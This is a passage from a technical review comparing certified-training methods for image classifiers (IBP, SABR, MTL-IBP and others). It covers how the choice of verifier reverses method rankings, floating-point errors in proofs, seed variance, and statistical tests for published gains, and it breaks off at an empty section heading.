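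They call the experiment preliminary because they stopped verification after 300 seconds per image instead of 1,000, which may favour small networks. The wide network has twice as many ReLUs, and only half as many of its branch-and-bound subproblems fit on the graphics card at a time. They found that a shorter limit barely changes the fronts, but they checked this on the standard CNN7. SABR's better results with the standard network could therefore be partly an effect of the time limit.

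### Tighter bounds and network size

In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) compared IBP with tighter training bounds on networks of several sizes. Their tightest differentiable bound was DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN.

DeepPoly's difficulty is that its bound can jump when a weight changes slightly. Take the network $y = \text{ReLU}(x+w)+1$ with $x$ between −1 and 1. For $w$ just below zero, DeepPoly's lower bound on $y$ is 1, and for $w$ just above zero it is close to 0. IBP's lower bound is 1 on both sides. Gradient descent copes badly with such jumps, so Balauca and colleagues smooth the loss by averaging it over random changes to the weights:

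$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta+\delta)\big].$$

Their faster version approximates this by averaging the gradients at two randomly perturbed copies of the network. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, again using MN-BaB to verify every network.

| Setting | Network (parameters) | IBP | DeepPoly | DeepPoly, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
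| MNIST 0.1 | CNN3-tiny (1,100) | 82.46 | 68.47 | 82.66 |
| | CNN3 (5,200) | 91.23 | 90.04 | 91.88 |
| | CNN5 (166,000) | 95.82 | 95.95 | 97.15 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | CNN3 (6,800) | 37.69 | 36.72 | 41.14 |
| | CNN5 (281,000) | 45.36 | 53.16 | 54.91 |

Whether IBP or DeepPoly performs better depends on the network. Without smoothing, IBP does better on the three-layer networks, but DeepPoly does better on CNN5, by 7.80 points on CIFAR-10. Balauca and colleagues expect tightness to matter more in deeper networks because the errors of loose bounds multiply from layer to layer. But their CNN5 is also far larger than their CNN3, so the comparison can't separate the effect of depth from that of size.

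At the large radius of 8/255, however, smoothed DeepPoly certifies 25.25% on CNN5, compared with 29.12% for IBP. Starting from an IBP-trained network raises the DeepPoly result to 29.25%, still below MTL-IBP's 29.62%.

At small radii, smoothed DeepPoly also beats the newer IBP-based methods on the same network. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it leads MTL-IBP by 1.10 points on CNN5 and by 2.98 on CNN5-L, a wider version with 1.25 million parameters. Its 59.34% on CNN5-L is higher than the 55.99% that IBP achieves in CTBench on CNN7, which is nearly 14 times larger. It is still about five points below MTL-IBP on CNN7 (64.41%). Balauca and colleagues could not train CNN7 with DeepPoly because computing the bounds takes too long, so nobody knows whether the lead would persist on the network the field uses for rankings.

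### Carrying hyperparameters over to CNN5

CTBench's comparison of two codebases also tested a change of network, since it trained CNN5 with hyperparameters tuned on CNN7. The table doesn't name the dataset, but IBP's 92.88% in CTBench's own code fits only MNIST at radius 0.3. That figure is too high for CIFAR-10 or TinyImageNet, where no method comes near 90%, and too low for MNIST at radius 0.1, where even the 166,000-parameter CNN5 of Balauca and colleagues reaches 95.82% with IBP.

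On MNIST at 0.3, replacing CNN7 with CNN5 in CTBench's code lowers certified accuracy by 0.92 points for IBP, 1.06 for SABR and 1.41 for MTL-IBP. MTL-IBP drops from first to last, although the three methods are within 0.4 points of each other on both networks. Balauca and colleagues found the opposite order on their CNN5 in this setting, with 88.68% for MTL-IBP, 88.26% for SABR and 87.71% for IBP.

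The two tests differ in tuning, since Balauca and colleagues optimised SABR and MTL-IBP for each network instead of reusing settings from CNN7. They probably also use different networks, because "CNN5" refers to more than one design. The version that Kaulen and colleagues describe has about 4.3 million parameters on CIFAR-10, 15 times as many as the version of Balauca and colleagues.

### Which rankings survive

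The newer methods' lead over IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is very stable. Each row below compares methods within one study, in percentage points of certified accuracy.

| Network | Study | SABR over IBP | MTL-IBP over IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network | *Understanding Certified Training* | 6.4 | – |
| CNN5 (281,000 parameters) | Balauca and colleagues | 6.75 | 8.45 |
| CNN7 | *Understanding Certified Training* | 6.99 | – |
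| CNN7 | CTBench | 7.62 | 8.42 |
| CNN7, double width | *Understanding Certified Training* | 7.10 | – |

On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP also beats IBP on both networks, but its lead grows from 4.15 points on CNN5 to 7.91 on CNN7. At the large radii, the ranking of the IBP-based methods changes with the network and the tuning, as the results at 8/255 and on MNIST at 0.3 show.

Whether SABR or IBP-R scores higher at 2/255 may also depend on the network. SABR is 1.97 points ahead on CNN7, but IBP-R is 4.3 points ahead on the four-layer network (62.0% against 57.7%). On the four-layer network, however, the IBP-R score is quoted and the SABR score comes from a new run, so SABR may have had less tuning there.

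The experiments on Wide-ResNet and ResNeXt predate SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP, so they don't show whether these newer methods keep their lead on residual networks. Kaulen and colleagues have the fronts needed to compare SABR with MTL-IBP on the wide CNN7, but they discuss only the differences between networks for each method.

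## The same network under different verifiers

To see how much of a certified accuracy is due to the verifier, researchers can train a network once and check it with several verifiers. Mao and colleagues did this for six CTBench networks, and the ranking of the training methods reversed.

### How tight the bounds are

A small example shows why verifiers disagree. Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 2 and two hidden neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, that both compute $\text{ReLU}(x)$. Let the margin be

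$$m = 0.5 - h_1 + h_2.$$

The two neurons always cancel, so the margin is 0.5 for every input and the network is robust.

IBP uses only the range of each neuron, which is 0 to 2. It combines the worst value of each and gets a lower bound of $0.5 - 2 + 0 = -1.5$, so it cannot certify the network.

CROWN replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one above its graph and one below. If the ReLU's input $t$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, the upper line runs through the graph's two end points,

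$$\text{ReLU}(t) \le \frac{u\,(t-l)}{u-l},$$

and the lower line is $\alpha t$ for some slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Here the upper line is $2(x+1)/3$. CROWN sets $\alpha = 1$ if the input range reaches further above zero than below, as it does here, and otherwise sets it to 0. Using the upper line for $h_1$ and the lower line for $h_2$ gives

$$m \ge 0.5 - \tfrac{2}{3}(x+1) + x = -\tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{x}{3},$$

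which is at least −0.5. This is better than IBP because both lines depend on the same $x$, so much of it cancels. A refinement, α-CROWN, searches for the best slope. With $\alpha = 2/3$ the $x$ terms cancel completely and the bound rises to about −0.17, which is still not a proof.

CROWN-IBP and CROWN give the same result in this example because there is only one hidden layer. In deeper networks, both need the input range of every ReLU. CROWN-IBP computes these ranges with interval arithmetic, while CROWN uses straight lines for this step too, which takes more computation. The ranges matter because the largest gap between the upper line and the ReLU is $-ul/(u-l)$. The gap is 2/3 in the example, and doubling the range to $[-2,4]$ would double it to 4/3.

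auto_LiRPA is the bounding library behind the verifier α,β-CROWN. According to its *Examples* documentation, IBP usually gives very loose bounds on the adversarially trained demonstration network, CROWN gives reasonably tight bounds almost instantly, and α-CROWN gives the tightest bounds within a few seconds.

### Splitting the unstable neurons

Both neurons in the example are unstable, meaning that their input can be positive or negative. Suppose that a branch-and-bound verifier splits $h_1$:

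- If $h_1$ is active, it equals $x$, so $m = 0.5 - x + h_2$. Since $h_2 \ge x$, the margin is at least 0.5.
- If $h_1$ is inactive, it equals 0, so $m = 0.5 + h_2$. Since $h_2 \ge 0$, the margin is again at least 0.5.

One split therefore proves a property that none of the bounds could prove alone. On a real network, the verifier must usually split more neurons within each case until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. Each split can double the number of cases, so 30 successive splits could produce about a billion cases.

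The three verifiers mainly used in certified training research, MN-BaB, OVAL and α,β-CROWN, share this scheme but tighten the bounds differently. MN-BaB adds constraints that link several neurons. In the example, the constraint $h_1 \le h_2$ would prove robustness without any split. α,β-CROWN uses optimised slopes and includes the split conditions in the bounds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists several later additions to it, including cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of neuron values, and a method for discarding parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample. α,β-CROWN came first among the seven ranked tools in the 2025 competition.

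### Six networks, three verifiers

Mao and colleagues verified their CIFAR-10 networks at radius 2/255 with interval bounds, with CROWN-IBP bounds and with MN-BaB. The last column gives the share of test images, in percentage points, that MN-BaB did not certify and no attack broke. All other figures are percentages of the test set.

| Training method | Natural | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB | Adversarial | Unresolved |
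|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 56.10 | 0.11 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 | 57.28 | 0.17 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 | 62.62 | 1.35 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 65.56 | 1.95 |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 | 66.09 | 1.88 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 67.69 | 3.28 |

The training methods rank in exactly the opposite order under MN-BaB as under interval bounds. MTL-IBP trails IBP by 53.60 points with interval bounds and by 31.26 with CROWN-IBP bounds, but leads by 8.42 with MN-BaB. A researcher with only a fast verifier would have concluded that new training methods had become steadily worse over five years.

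The training losses explain most of this. IBP training minimises the same bound that the IBP verifier computes, so the resulting network is easy for that verifier to certify. In CTBench's MTL-IBP run at this radius, the IBP loss had a weight of only 0.01, which was enough to keep the network verifiable by branch and bound but not to make its intervals narrow.

The reversal also appears outside CTBench's code. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations for the same radius and verified them with CROWN, the CROWN-IBP network reached 53.97%, IBP 53.21%, MTL-IBP 50.09% and SABR 46.29%. The older methods still lead, but by much less than with the looser bounds. At 8/255, SABR leads and all four networks are within 2.14 points of each other.

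The MN-BaB column is a better guide to which network is more robust, because a network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified and adversarial accuracy. The IBP network is robust on at most 56.10% of the images and the MTL-IBP network on at least 64.41%, so no future verifier or attack can reverse their order. The order of IBP, CROWN-IBP and TAPS is also settled, and all three rank below SABR. The possible ranges of SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP overlap, so any of the three could come first under a better verifier.

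### What a stronger verifier adds to an old baseline

Switching from interval bounds to MN-BaB raises certified accuracy by 1.77 points for the IBP network, 7.19 points for the CROWN-IBP network and 63.79 points for the MTL-IBP network. Even the two smaller gains matter when a paper evaluates its new method with a complete verifier and the baseline with a fast one.

The published score for IBP is 52.85%. CTBench's IBP network scores 55.99% with a stronger verifier and 54.22% with interval bounds. If the published score also came from interval bounds, as Shi and colleagues' other IBP scores did, then the stronger verifier accounts for 1.77 points of the 3.14-point gain and better training for the other 1.37.

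SABR's published lead over IBP at this radius was 9.99 points, though that comparison used MN-BaB only for SABR. Adding 1.77 points to the IBP baseline would reduce the lead to about 8.2 points. Most of SABR's lead is therefore real, but running a strong verifier on only the new network gives it an advantage larger than many published improvements.

### Agreement between complete verifiers

Switching between complete verifiers seems to matter far less. Mao and colleagues ran MN-BaB and OVAL on CIFAR-10 networks and counted how many of the 10,000 test images each verifier certified.

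| Radius | Certified by both | Certified by only one | Certified by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 6,436 | 15 | 3,549 |
| 8/255 | 3,537 | 9 | 6,454 |

Mao and colleagues do not name the networks, but among the CTBench scores only MTL-IBP's fit the counts at both radii. In that case, MN-BaB alone certified 5 images at 2/255 and OVAL alone certified 10. Using OVAL instead of MN-BaB would raise the score from 64.41% to 64.46%, and counting every image that either program certified would raise it to 64.51%. They judged this gain too small to justify the much longer verification time, and used only MN-BaB.

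They also compare the counts with those expected if the two programs failed independently, in which case 4,585 images at 2/255 would be certified by only one. That is a weak test, since any two competent verifiers would agree on the easier images. The count of 15 is more informative because it limits the effect of swapping these two programs to about a tenth of a point.

The result covers two closely related programs and probably one training method. It does not include α,β-CROWN, and a different verifier could do better on the MTL-IBP network at 2/255, where 3.28% of the images remain unresolved. Results also depend on the verifier's settings. Kaulen and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN needs careful tuning to perform best, but they left it at its defaults to avoid favouring any training method. Leads of a few hundredths of a point between networks verified by different programs, such as AD-CERT's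 on MNIST, are therefore too small to interpret.

### Fast verification as a stand-in

Kaulen and colleagues' automated search relied on fast verifiers. To check how closely these agree with complete verification, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same $n$ networks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between network $i$'s two ranks. A value of 1 means identical orders, 0 means no relation and −1 means exactly reversed orders. The number of networks is in brackets.

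| Setting | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 0.74 (11) | 0.85 (10) | 0.67 (11) | 0.33 (10) |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 1.00 (13) | 1.00 (8) | 0.84 (12) | 0.98 (12) |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | 0.62 (9) | 0.70 (5) | 0.39 (7) | 1.00 (2) |

The average correlation is 0.76, which Kaulen and colleagues describe as high overall. Fast verification is almost a perfect substitute for complete verification at 8/255, where the four correlations average 0.95, but not at 2/255, where they average 0.65. Kaulen and colleagues explain that complete verification brings smaller gains at large radii. De Palma and colleagues' published MTL-IBP scores fit that explanation, since complete verification adds 11.89 points to the fast result at 2/255 and only 0.80 at 8/255.

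The perfect rank correlation for MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet is weak evidence because it compares only two networks, which can only be in the same order or in reverse. The correlation of 0.33 at 2/255 is also uncertain, since one of that size easily arises by chance with ten networks. Their squared rank differences add up to 110, compared with an average of 165 for a random order. The fast verifier may therefore have barely helped the search rank the best MTL-IBP networks.

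As Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge, they could calculate these correlations only for networks that had already done well under fast verification, so the table omits any network that the fast verifiers wrongly rejected. CTBench's MTL-IBP network, which has the highest certified accuracy in that benchmark, could be one of them. It reaches only 23.31% with CROWN-IBP bounds, and the search required at least 40%, so the search would have rejected it unless full CROWN certified another 17% of the test images.

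All of these correlations compare networks trained with the same method. Across methods, the CTBench networks have a correlation of −1 between interval bounds and MN-BaB, and CROWN-IBP bounds do little better at −0.94. A fast verifier can help tune a method at large radii, but it gives the wrong answer about robustness when used to choose between methods at small radii.

### How long to let the verifier run

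With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, verifying all 10,000 test images could take 116 days for one network. The actual time is far shorter because most images are easy to verify. On the MTL-IBP front at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues needed an average of 47 seconds per image, compared with 7 seconds for IBP.

Shortening the limit to 100 seconds saved about 1,100 hours for MTL-IBP and cut SABR's total from 1,585 hours to 227. The shorter limit saves at most 900 seconds per image, so at least 4.4% of the MTL-IBP checks must have run past 100 seconds, and this small group used most of the computing time. On TinyImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues needed a limit of 250 seconds to reproduce the fronts accurately. This limit cut the total from 208 hours to 119 for MTL-IBP and from 888 to 445 for SABR.

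The main text states that the shorter limit preserves the final CIFAR-10 fronts, while the appendix states more cautiously that it recovers most of the configurations on them. Longer limits moved the fronts towards higher certified accuracy without changing their shape much. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend short limits for finding good configurations and long ones for final published scores.

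A limit in seconds also allows different amounts of computation on different machines. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, calculate that a quarter of an H100 graphics card matches a whole V100 in single-precision arithmetic, so 1,000 seconds on an H100 allow roughly four times as much work as on a V100. The verification competition reduces this problem by offering machines of equal cost and adjusting each tool's time limit for its start-up time. It also caps the total time at six hours per benchmark, which would allow about two seconds per image on the full CIFAR-10 test set.

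### Cheap certificates or long proofs

Kaulen and colleagues want the field to concentrate on networks that take little compute to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images. They argue that this would lower the computing barrier noted above, and that short time limits are enough to tell methods apart.

The evidence supports a 100-second limit much better than it supports giving up branch and bound. The verifier still splits neurons under the shorter limit, and the fronts stay largely the same. Using interval bounds alone reverses the ranking and would shift research back towards plain IBP. The proposal therefore depends on what "cheap" means, and Kaulen and colleagues do not set a threshold.

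The right choice also depends on what the certificate is for. If a machine has to certify each new camera image before acting on it, a proof that takes several minutes would arrive too late. Interval bounds are fast enough, and with them the IBP network could certify about 54% of images like those in the test set, while the MTL-IBP network could certify fewer than 1%. If the aim is to find out which network is more robust, verification time does not matter to the eventual user, and the longer proofs give a more accurate answer.

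Reporting two certified accuracies for each network, one from a stated fast verifier and one from branch and bound, would serve both purposes. It would add little computation, because CTBench already runs IBP and CROWN-IBP before MN-BaB.

### When a proof is wrong

All of these comparisons assume that the certificates are correct. Verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round after each operation. In single precision, for example, adding 0.00000001 to 1 gives exactly 1, so a tiny margin can vanish or change sign.

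Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit this. They used adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes the problem to a commercial optimiser. Their attack has three steps:

1. They darken a test image until the verifier only just certifies it, so that darkening it by less than another ten-millionth would lose the certificate.
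2. They use the verifier to find the point in the ball where the margin is closest to zero.
3. They add random changes of at most 0.0000002 to that point, staying inside the ball, until the network running on a real computer misclassifies it.

The result is an image the verifier has ruled out. The third step works because such tiny changes make the network's output fluctuate almost at random, even when no ReLU switches between active and inactive. Jia and Rinard tested five ways of computing a convolution, two on CPUs and three on GPUs. Each rounds differently, so a certificate can hold on one machine and fail on another, and the attack has to search separately for each. They also fooled CROWN, an incomplete verifier, by designing the network's architecture and weights themselves.

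Jia and Rinard built their images to lie almost exactly on the decision boundary, so their attack does not show that many ordinary certificates are wrong. A certified test image is at risk only if its smallest margin is about as small as the rounding error. But branch and bound can stop as soon as its bound is above zero, so a published certificate may rest on a very small positive bound. Requiring a slightly larger bound would protect against accidental errors, but Jia and Rinard argue that such patches cannot stop a deliberate attacker. They recommend verifiers that account for rounding in both the proof and the deployed network, or networks that use only low-precision integers.

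Two later findings suggest that the problem persists. Le and Cao report that 3% of verification tools' verdicts were wrong on a benchmark that Edoardo Manino and co-workers built in 2025 to expose floating-point errors. They also report that, in the 2025 competition, the same verification could give different results on different hardware because of rounding. If 3% of the MTL-IBP network's certificates at 2/255 were wrong, its certified accuracy would fall by 1.9 points, enough to put it behind STAPS and SABR. But a benchmark designed to provoke errors probably overstates how often they occur on ordinary test images.

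The competition gives a tool 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for a timeout and −150 for an incorrect result, so one error cancels 15 correct answers. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply an input that the organisers can run through the network. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues judged counterexamples only by their inputs, because some of the outputs that tools had recorded were missing or differed from the recomputed ones. Checking counterexamples catches a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

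Comparisons of certified training have weaker safeguards. Researchers usually run one verifier, and a wrong certificate raises the score as much as a correct one. CTBench's adversarial accuracies offer a partial check, since an image that was both certified and successfully attacked would reveal an error. But Mao and colleagues used MN-BaB's search for counterexamples as part of the attack, so the check is not fully independent. For the 15 images that only one of MN-BaB and OVAL certified, they do not report whether the other verifier ran out of time or found a counterexample. Only a counterexample would suggest a wrong proof, so publishing the verdict for each image would let others look for contradictions.

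## Random seeds and tuning on the test set

Two training runs that differ only in random seed produce different networks, which usually differ in certified accuracy. One method's lead over another means little unless it is larger than the differences that seeds alone produce. If researchers try many seeds or settings and publish the best test score, that score will on average be too high.

### Three seeds per method

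Mao and colleagues trained each of their six certified methods with three seeds in every setting. The standard deviation of certified accuracy ranges from 0.03 points, for IBP and SABR on MNIST at 0.1, to 0.68 points, for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. In the table below, the typical standard deviation is the square root of the average variance over the six methods. The last column compares three-seed means.

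| Setting | Range of standard deviations (points) | Typical standard deviation (points) | Best method's lead over IBP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | 0.03 to 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| MNIST 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 0.09 to 0.68 | 0.42 | 8.68 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 0.18 to 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | 0.19 to 0.42 | 0.26 | 7.62 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, the lead over IBP is 20 to 30 times the typical standard deviation, so seed variation can't explain it. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the lead is about as large as the standard deviation, and on MNIST at 0.3 it is smaller.

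Leads among the newer methods are harder to establish. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CTBench's main table gives MTL-IBP 64.41% and STAPS 64.21%, a lead of 0.20 points from one run each. Over three seeds, MTL-IBP averages 64.00% with a standard deviation of 0.37, and STAPS averages 63.96% with 0.27. The lead shrinks to 0.04 points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.37^2 + 0.27^2}{3}} \approx 0.26.$$

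If MTL-IBP really were 0.2 points better, an experiment would need about 40 seeds per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 8/255, STAPS is fifth of six in the single-run table, with 35.11%, but has the highest three-seed mean, 35.32%.

Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The usual 95% confidence interval extends from about half the estimate to six times it, so the true value for MTL-IBP, estimated at 0.37, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.3. The typical values in the table are more reliable because each combines six methods.

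Mao and colleagues conclude that their improvements over published scores are significant and mostly exceed three standard deviations. In their results, the mean certified accuracy exceeds the published score by more than three standard deviations in 15 of 30 cases, and in none of the six cases at 8/255.

A small standard deviation also doesn't show that a method was well tuned. CTBench's SABR has a standard deviation of only 0.20 points on TinyImageNet, yet its mean of 21.14% is more than five points below De Palma's re-runs. Repeating a run with different seeds shows how much one configuration's results vary, but not whether an untried configuration would do better.

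### The best of three runs

Reporting the best of several seeds raises a score by a predictable amount. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

1. Two runs differ by $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 1.13\sigma$ on average.
2. Three runs form three pairs. The gap between the highest and lowest run is half the sum of the three pairwise gaps, so it averages $3 \times 1.13\sigma/2 \approx 1.69\sigma$.
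3. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the highest run is on average half that gap above the mean, or $0.85\sigma$.

With the typical standard deviations above, reporting the best of three runs instead of the mean adds about 0.36 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.30 at 8/255. The gain at 8/255 is almost two thirds of MTL-IBP's published lead over IBP (0.47 points). The gain grows to about $1.16\sigma$ with five runs and $1.54\sigma$ with ten.

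If both methods in a comparison report the best of three runs and their results vary equally between runs, the gains cancel on average. But the results may not vary equally. If the estimated standard deviations are right, reporting the best of three at 2/255 would add 0.58 points to IBP and 0.08 to TAPS.

The number of runs behind a published score also differs between papers. Mao and colleagues describe the earlier results as the best of three seeds, but this doesn't seem to be true of all of them. De Palma and colleagues repeated their MTL-IBP and CC-IBP experiments three more times on only one benchmark, which suggests that their other scores come from one run each. Shi and colleagues trained five times. Later tables quote their IBP score at 8/255 as 34.97%, but the mean of the five runs is 34.42%. The quoted score is probably the best of the five, and it exceeds the mean by 0.55 points,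 which is more than MTL-IBP's published lead over the quoted score.

### Sampling error and paired comparison

Even a single fixed network has an uncertain score, because the test images are only a sample of the images it might meet. If a network can certify a share $p$ of all such images, its score on $n$ random ones has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $p = 0.64$, the standard error is 0.48 percentage points with 10,000 images and 4.8 points with 100. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 63.1% to 64.9% on the full CIFAR-10 test set, but from 54.6% to 73.4% on 100 images.

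Applying this formula separately to two networks exaggerates the uncertainty about which is better, because both are tested on the same images and an image that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Only images that exactly one network certifies contribute to the difference between them. If network A alone certifies $b$ images and network B alone certifies $c$, then A leads by $b-c$ images, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{b+c}$.

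Suppose network A certifies 6,400 of 10,000 images and network B certifies 6,300. If their successes were unrelated, A alone would certify about 2,368 images and B alone about 2,268. A's lead of 100 images would then have a standard error of 68, making it weak evidence that A is better. If the networks instead disagreed on only 140 images, with A alone certifying 120 and B alone certifying 20, the standard error would be 12 and A would clearly be the better network.

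Mao and colleagues counted how many of their six networks certified each test image. One can use these counts to calculate how often two networks disagree, averaged over all 15 pairs.

| Setting | Images on which two networks disagree | Standard error of the lead, paired (points) | Standard error with separate test sets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | 73 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| MNIST 0.3 | 163 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
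| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 1,509 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 1,120 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Pairing roughly halves the standard error. At 2/255, an average pair of networks would still need a lead of about 76 images, or 0.76 points, to pass the usual 5% test, and MTL-IBP's single-run lead over STAPS is 20 images. Those two networks may well disagree on fewer images than the average pair, because the average includes much weaker networks such as IBP's. But even if they disagreed on only 500 images, the standard error would be 22 images, which is more than the lead. An exact test needs the list of images that each network certified, and a table of percentages doesn't include it.

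A paired test compares two trained networks, so its result may not hold for the methods that produced them. Retraining with another seed could reverse the ranking. A claim about methods therefore needs several seeds as well as enough images.

### Le and Cao's much larger variation

Le and Cao reported far more variation than CTBench did and concluded that published gains in certified robustness are probably unconvincing. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST with different seeds, stopping each when it reached 99.4% test accuracy, and ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images with a limit of five minutes per image. They did the same with a dataset of Mars photographs for recognising frost, stopping at 84% accuracy. They also split each set of 100 images in half and correlated the ten networks' scores on the two halves.

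| Dataset | Radius | Mean certified (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 0.989 |
| | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 0.986 |
| | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 0.966 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| | 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 | 0.416 |
| | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 0.311 |
| | 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 | 0.455 |
| | 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 | 0.576 |
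| | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 0.733 |

They compared these figures with the largest gain in each of 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gave a confidence interval. The gains range from 2.04 to 9.85 points, all smaller than the 28.9 points on MNIST and the 11.8 on the Mars images. The 11 papers include SABR (7.26 points) and CROWN-IBP (9.85 points), though much of CROWN-IBP's lead came from the choice of verifiers.

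The comparison is not valid for certified training, mainly because Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way. Ordinary training does not control how a network behaves away from the training images, so the network's robustness can differ a lot between seeds. Results from certified training vary far less. In CTBench, the largest standard deviation on MNIST at radius 0.1 is 0.10 points, although that radius is 14 times as large as 0.007. SABR's gain of 7.26 points is more than ten times the largest standard deviation that Mao and colleagues found for any method in any setting.

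The choice of radius also magnifies the variation. Between radii of 0.006 and 0.008, mean certified accuracy on MNIST falls by about 30 points for each 0.001 increase. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a real but much less dramatic difference of about 0.001, or 14% of 0.007, in the radius the networks withstand. At a radius where nearly all images or nearly none can be certified, the same ten networks would have had almost the same certified accuracy.

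The Mars results may partly reflect the small number of test images. If each image's outcome varied independently between seeds, the standard deviation on 100 images could reach about 5 points, and at five of the six radii it was between 4.9 and 6.3. The correlations between halves point the same way. On MNIST they are close to 1, so the differences between those networks are clearly real. On the Mars images the correlation was as low as 0.311, at radius 0.0006, and they concluded that a lucky seed may not stay lucky on new data. But scores on 50 images are noisy, and noise alone lowers a correlation. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how much of the variance in the full 100-image score would persist on other images. With a correlation of $r$ between the halves, the share is

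$$\frac{2r}{1+r} = \frac{0.622}{1.311} \approx 0.47.$$

This would reduce the standard deviation at that radius from 5.9 points to about 4. With only ten networks, the correlation is uncertain, so this is a rough correction.

The stopping rule further complicates Le and Cao's finding that certified accuracy varied up to 500 times as much as ordinary accuracy, which had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points on MNIST. Stopping every network at the same test accuracy makes their ordinary accuracy similar by design. It also lets the length of training differ between seeds, which could add to the variation in robustness.

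Ten networks were enough to support the claim on MNIST, where a chi-square test strongly confirms that the standard deviation exceeds 9.85 points. On the Mars images, the test gives a p-value of 0.171 for exceeding 9.85 points and 0.0456 for exceeding 8.5, the second-largest published gain. The 0.0456 result is borderline, and it uses the largest of six standard deviations without correcting for that choice. The next largest, 6.3 points, is below both thresholds.

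Le and Cao's advice to publish confidence intervals is still sound. CTBench's standard deviations are large enough to cast doubt on leads of a few tenths of a point on CIFAR-10, but not on the large gains.

### Configurations that suit one seed

Tuning also lets luck affect the score. The automated search by Kaulen and colleagues trains each configuration only once, so a mediocre configuration with a lucky run can land on the Pareto front while a better one with an unlucky run does not.

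Suppose that 20 configurations all have a true average of 64% and that seeds cause a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The best of the 20 single runs will score about 64.75% on average, because the highest of 20 normally distributed scores lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If researchers retrain that configuration with new seeds, it will average about 64%.

Kaulen and colleagues retrained each configuration on their fronts with three seeds. The averaged results no longer formed a front, since some configurations dominated others. The researchers acknowledge that the search may overfit to the training seed, and note that even the same seed can give noticeably different networks because GPU computations aren't fully deterministic. Averaging several runs per trial would solve most of the problem, but they consider it infeasible. Three runs per trial would have increased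 their search from 7,528 GPU hours to about 22,600.

Their threshold for a significant difference is 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they observed. This is lenient for comparing two single runs. If both methods have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.71, and two equally good methods will differ by more than 0.5 points almost half the time. Many of the gains in their study, including those of SABR on TinyImageNet, are much larger. The differences between the ends of the fronts at 8/255 are smaller, and different seeds could produce them.

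CTBench shows signs of the same effect. Its main comparison uses a single seed, so Mao and colleagues presumably chose the hyperparameters using that seed. In 23 of the 30 combinations of method and setting, the certified accuracy in the main table is higher than the three-seed mean. If that seed had no advantage over the others, this would happen in 23 or more combinations only about 0.3% of the time. The average excess is 0.13 points over all settings and 0.20 on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. At 2/255, the excess is 0.67 points for IBP and 0.41 for MTL-IBP. If the main-table run is one of the three, the other two MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 averaged only about 63.8% certified accuracy.

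All the methods share this seed and mostly the same network, so initial weights that suit CNN7 could also help several methods at once. Either way, the three-seed means are better estimates of the results a new user would get.

### Choosing settings by their test scores

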